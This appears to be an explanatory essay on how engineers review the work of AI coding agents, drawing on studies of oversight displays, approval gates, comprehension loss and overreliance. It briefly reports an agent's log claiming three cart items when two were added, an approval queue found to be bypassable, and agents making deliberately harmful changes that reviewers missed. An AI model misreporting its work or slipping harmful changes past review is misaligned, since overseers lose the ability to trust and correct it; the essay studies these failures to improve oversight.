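In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) expects developers to stop reviewing code themselves, just as they stopped writing it by hand after once insisting on it. He has made not reading any code the starting constraint for his own work, and wants tests, guardrails and monitoring to catch problems instead. But he admits that it isn't yet safe to stop reading code.

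The blogger apenwarr argues that companies add layers of review as they grow because mistakes become more expensive, but that each layer slows them down and more checks are only one way to improve quality. Time spent reviewing could go into better specifications or protected tests. The company that He and colleagues studied also let many more changes through without human review and saw no sudden drop in quality, although the data didn't include incidents.

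All of this supports no longer reading many changes line by line. The case is much weaker for changes where a mistake could do serious damage that a quick fix wouldn't undo. Neither Yegge nor Martin gives a defect rate that would show how much weaker.

Part of the reason for keeping a named person doesn't depend on whether that person reads the code. Somebody has to decide which kinds of change may skip review, notice when the audits get worse, and stop the automatic merging. Jarmak argues that naming someone is useless unless that person can reject the work, ask for evidence, narrow the task or let it resume. This argument comes from Jarmak's experience building a queue to hold actions for human approval. An audit later found ways around the queue, because some scripts carried on when a required component was missing.

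A team can test this by rejecting a real change and checking that it doesn't merge. The change also has to wait for the decision, because a rejection after deployment comes too late to prevent the mistake. Jarmak's own agents send a person a question they can answer in one line, with the options, a recommendation, and the reason the agents can't decide alone. This should make each decision quicker, but Jarmak hasn't measured the time saved or how many defects get through. Jarmak also acknowledges that the research on accountability is mostly surveys, frameworks and position papers.

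Under this arrangement, changes to the CSV button's position could merge automatically, with occasional audits, while changes to whose invoices the export includes would wait for a named engineer. That engineer would see mostly unusual and difficult cases, and Jarmak warns that people who handle only rare problems can lose their feel for how the system normally behaves. Random audits may also help with this, because they regularly give the engineer ordinary changes to read.

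## What reviewers notice and miss

The engineer assigns the CSV export, spends an hour on other work, and then opens the session to review the result. The session contains the prompt, the log, the work report, a recording and a 120-line diff. The engineer has to remember what the job was, read the summary, judge the evidence, inspect the change, and then accept, redirect or reject it.

### Five steps through a finished session

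To work out what the agent was asked to do, an engineer needs the prompt and everything that later changed it, such as a steering message to leave out cancelled invoices. In a long log, that message may be hundreds of events below the prompt. The pull request may restate the task in the agent's words, so an engineer who reads only the pull request can adopt the agent's misreading without noticing. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) describes a longer-term version of this problem called intent debt, in which a team loses the goals and reasons behind its code.

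Reading the work report is the quickest way for the engineer to get reacquainted with the job. The most useful thing it could include would be the agent's assumption that "whatever the user currently sees" means the current page. But an agent won't list an assumption it hasn't identified, so the engineer has to consider other ways to read the prompt.

To judge the evidence, the engineer needs to know the test conditions and which checks the agent did not run. For example, the recording of the export may not show how many invoices the demo account holds.

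A reviewer who reads every line of the diff can still miss the 25-invoice mistake. One new line calls the app's existing function for fetching invoices, which looks sensible, and the limit of 25 is in a file the agent never touched. Diffs from agents also tend to be long. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified were consistently longer than the reference patches.

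Some of what an agent does doesn't appear in the diff. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data and reading a file can expose a password. In their survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so awareness alone doesn't seem to make people careful.

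To decide whether to redirect an agent, an engineer needs to know how much work the correction will create. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) said they felt they had to review all the code again after each fix, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. A display of what changed since the last review would shorten this step. Some developers also found that an agent they corrected partway through a run didn't get back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started over.

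### How experienced developers supervise agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They wrote instruction files, listed things the agent must never delete, and drafted plans with it. They also split large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer wrote the most important lines of code by hand when the agent kept misunderstanding what was needed.

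Reviewers rarely watched the agent while it ran. With small tasks, they could wait for the result. When they noticed trouble, it was usually because a run was taking unusually long or a conversation had gone on for too many turns.

Most of what they discussed was the review afterwards. How thorough it was depended on the project. One developer approved every line of code that went into a larger system, because colleagues would ask how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Several relied on shortcuts, each of which can fail:

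| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Check the agent's plan instead of its code | The agent may not follow the plan, or may carry it out badly |
| Treat passing tests as proof | In *FeatureArc*, nearly half of the stages where the agent's last test passed failed the hidden tests |
| Skim summaries, explanations and the names of functions | A well-named function can contain a wrong condition |
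| Trust the agent in unfamiliar territory | The developer can't recognize an error |

The last shortcut tempts even people who read everything. One developer who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed. This helps when the agents' mistakes are unrelated, but in Gao's study Qwen and Devstral agreed on a wrong patch.

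Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. This seems fair, because nobody can read everything that several agents produce. But interviews can't show how many defects each shortcut lets through. These developers also mostly delegated small tasks, whereas someone reviewing an hour of a remote agent's work has more to skim and remembers less of the run to compare it with.

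### Three studies of people checking an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) measured how often people catch an agent's mistakes. The agent, Magentic-UI, can run code but mainly used a web browser in these studies, so the tasks were closer to online research than to code review. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

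In the initial study, participants ran three tasks at once. The screen showed the agent's plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Participants could correct the agent or try again, but many final results were still wrong:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 |
| Save all of a website's tuna appetizers to a file | 5 of 10 |
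| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three added items and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

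Eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running and return later, as users of remote agents do. But most found the record long and repetitive, and one said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back". Some wanted to return to the step that went wrong, change it and continue from there. Another participant noticed that the agent was using an unofficial website and said this defeated the purpose, but trusted the answer anyway.

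The next study tested three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" summary explained the answer in prose with links to screenshots. A "specification" summary gave a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, were told to imagine they were returning to a finished task.

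| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

These counts are inferred from the published percentages. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgment. Each display came with different tasks, so participants may have done best with the specification partly because the errors in its tasks were easier to find. They also took the longest with the specification and returned to the full record more often than with the other two displays.

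Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable, but a sensible sequence of steps can still include a step that was done badly.

### Faster, more confident and no better at catching errors

The display in the last study combined the specification with the full record. Each requirement had a green check, yellow question mark or red X to show whether the agent had met it, and clicking the requirement took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

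Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report no meaningful improvement in accuracy, which rose from 72.9% to 77.1%. Their averages also reveal where the small difference came from:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
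| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with either display. The gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the original display.

The confidence ratings may matter more. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, so doubt was a useful reason to recheck. With the new display, the two groups were about equally sure, so a reviewer who rechecks only when unsure would lose most of that warning.

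These results are uncertain. The speed difference could be due to chance, and the increase in confidence when people were wrong only just reached the usual statistical threshold. There were only 11 wrongly accepted answers per display. Participants could also do the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a benefit the new display would have in everyday use, when people would put in less effort.

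The green checks may explain some of the false confidence. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own record. The display made that record easier to read but didn't verify it, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display marked it as met too.

### A map of the codebase

Code reviewers can also look at how the parts of a program fit together. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a map of a project that updates as an agent works. A model divides the project into at most about eight modules by function, and arrows show how they interact. Modules the agent is editing blink, and those it has changed stay highlighted until the developer's next request.

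For the CSV button, a map could show that the export depends on the module that fetches invoices, which would lead the engineer to the 25-row limit outside the diff. The map might not show the limit itself.

Sixteen people took part in the study, half with the map and half with only the chat panel. Each directed an agent through three successive changes to a copy of Python-Markdown, a program that turns formatted text into web pages. Every change passed its tests. Participants then answered questions about the code and could still look at the project while answering.

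| Median result | With the map | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the new features (0 to 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Extra time on later tasks, compared with the first | 0.4 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Mental demand (0 to 6) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Trust in the agent (4 to 20) | 17 | 18 |

Each group earned 44 of a possible 128 points on the main test. People with the map earned more of those points for explaining how components relate (37 versus 27) and fewer for finding exact locations in the code. This could be a good trade, because a developer can search for a forgotten location. But most of the differences could be due to chance, and a model did all the scoring. The steadier pace is the clearest result, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

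Participants used the map mostly to look around and made 43 of their 47 requests through chat. After 19 updates that named changed modules, they inspected an affected part of the map nine times before making their next request. All eight admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. One wanted diffs, and another wanted to write tests that the agent couldn't see. The study didn't test code review, so it can't show whether a map helps people find defects.

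### Matching the evidence to the question

Wang and colleagues propose that agents choose the form of evidence to suit the task and the user. A change to a web page should come with a preview that someone can judge at a glance. A program that processes data might come with a short document explaining its steps, including how it handles missing values. Experienced developers often prefer to inspect the code, while beginners rely more on explanations and visible results.

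They also argue that tests aren't always the best evidence. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, the reviewer has to read the tests instead of the code, to check whether they match the request.

The main forms of evidence hide different things:

| Form | What it shows well | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | What the agent did, and in what order | One important step among hundreds |
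| Summary | The overall result | Whatever the agent left out or misunderstood |
| Diff | The exact lines that changed | Unchanged code that the new lines depend on |
| Demonstration | How a feature looks and behaves | Cases that the agent didn't try |
| Map | Which parts of the program a change affects | Why the agent made the change, and whether it works |

A screenshot is enough to judge the CSV button's position, but to judge whose invoices a user can export, the engineer needs both a recording of a rejected request and the lines of code that reject it.

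Wang and colleagues offer this as a research proposal and don't test it. The same mistake could also affect both the agent's work and its choice of evidence. For example, if it mistakes the button for the difficult part of the job, it will provide a clear picture of the button but may omit evidence for the part that is actually difficult. A team can reduce this risk by specifying in the prompt what evidence each acceptance criterion requires.

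### Losing familiarity with the code

Developers remember some of the reasons behind code they wrote, which helps them review it later. Participants in the ParallelPilot study described losing this kind of familiarity when a dashboard tracked their agents, and their sense of control barely changed. Researchers call the gap between what software does and what its developers understand "comprehension debt" or "cognitive debt".

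In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured this loss among 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one small Java program by hand and another with the help of a chat model. The researchers then planted errors in both programs, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, and asked the participant to find them. They hadn't mentioned this task beforehand, so that nobody would study the code unusually closely.

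On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves and finished 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less of the code. The model saved them time while programming, so a developer who never needs to return to the code may still benefit from using it.

These were single functions written through a chat window, whereas a remote agent does much more of the work. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website using either a chatbot or a coding agent. Students who used the agent did substantially worse on questions about what their code contained and what it was for. According to *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), the agent also gave students a head start that largely disappeared when they later had to extend the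 site without it.

However, Oertel and colleagues also cite a study of 21 people that found no major difference in understanding with and without AI. In another study, of 15 people, those who frequently checked the AI's work understood the code better, although they may have been more careful to begin with.

Some teams have agents maintain the code that people no longer understand. Developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described handing bugs back to the agent and relying on existing tests to check the repair. This works for faults the tests cover. But if a customer asks why the export omitted an invoice, somebody has to work out whether the code is wrong or the customer is mistaken, and the tests may not cover that case.

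### Easier to read or easier to check

Overreliance means accepting a system's wrong output when a reasonable check would have exposed it. Carelessness isn't the only cause. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues that treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefit. People in those experiments engaged more when checking was easier or the stakes were higher. Jarmak also cites a review by Fok and Weld, who concluded that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer.

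This suggests why a clearer display can save reviewers time without helping them catch more errors. A sentence such as "the export includes all 40 filtered invoices" is easy to read but gives the engineer nothing new to check. With a button that runs the export on a fresh account with 40 invoices, checking the claim would take less effort. None of these studies compared the two for code review.

What a display highlights also matters. Chou and colleagues cite a code-completion experiment in which programmers made faster and more targeted corrections when the display highlighted the parts of the suggested code they would probably need to edit, but not when it highlighted the parts the model had considered unlikely.

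A team can test a display on its own reviewers by planting known faults in old changes, as Oertel and colleagues did, and showing each change to some reviewers with the new display and to others without it. Wang and colleagues suggest a general measure for this kind of test:

verifiability = expected agreement between the reviewer's verdict and the truth

This measure can reward people for not reviewing. Suppose ten of 100 changes contain a defect. Someone who approves everything is right 90% of the time. A reviewer who catches six of the ten defects and wrongly rejects nine of the 90 good changes is right only 87% of the time. The team should count defects caught separately from good changes accepted, and ask reviewers how confident they were in the decisions they got wrong.

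The same test could help settle a larger disagreement. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people reading diffs are poorly placed to catch errors in AI-written code, and that agents can now do every job of code review at least as well. People's weak results here, and an earlier experiment in which most developers missed deliberately harmful changes by an agent, support only the first claim, because a reviewing agent can share the misreading that produced the error. A team could give its reviewing agent and its engineers the same planted faults, including some changes that work perfectly but do the wrong job.
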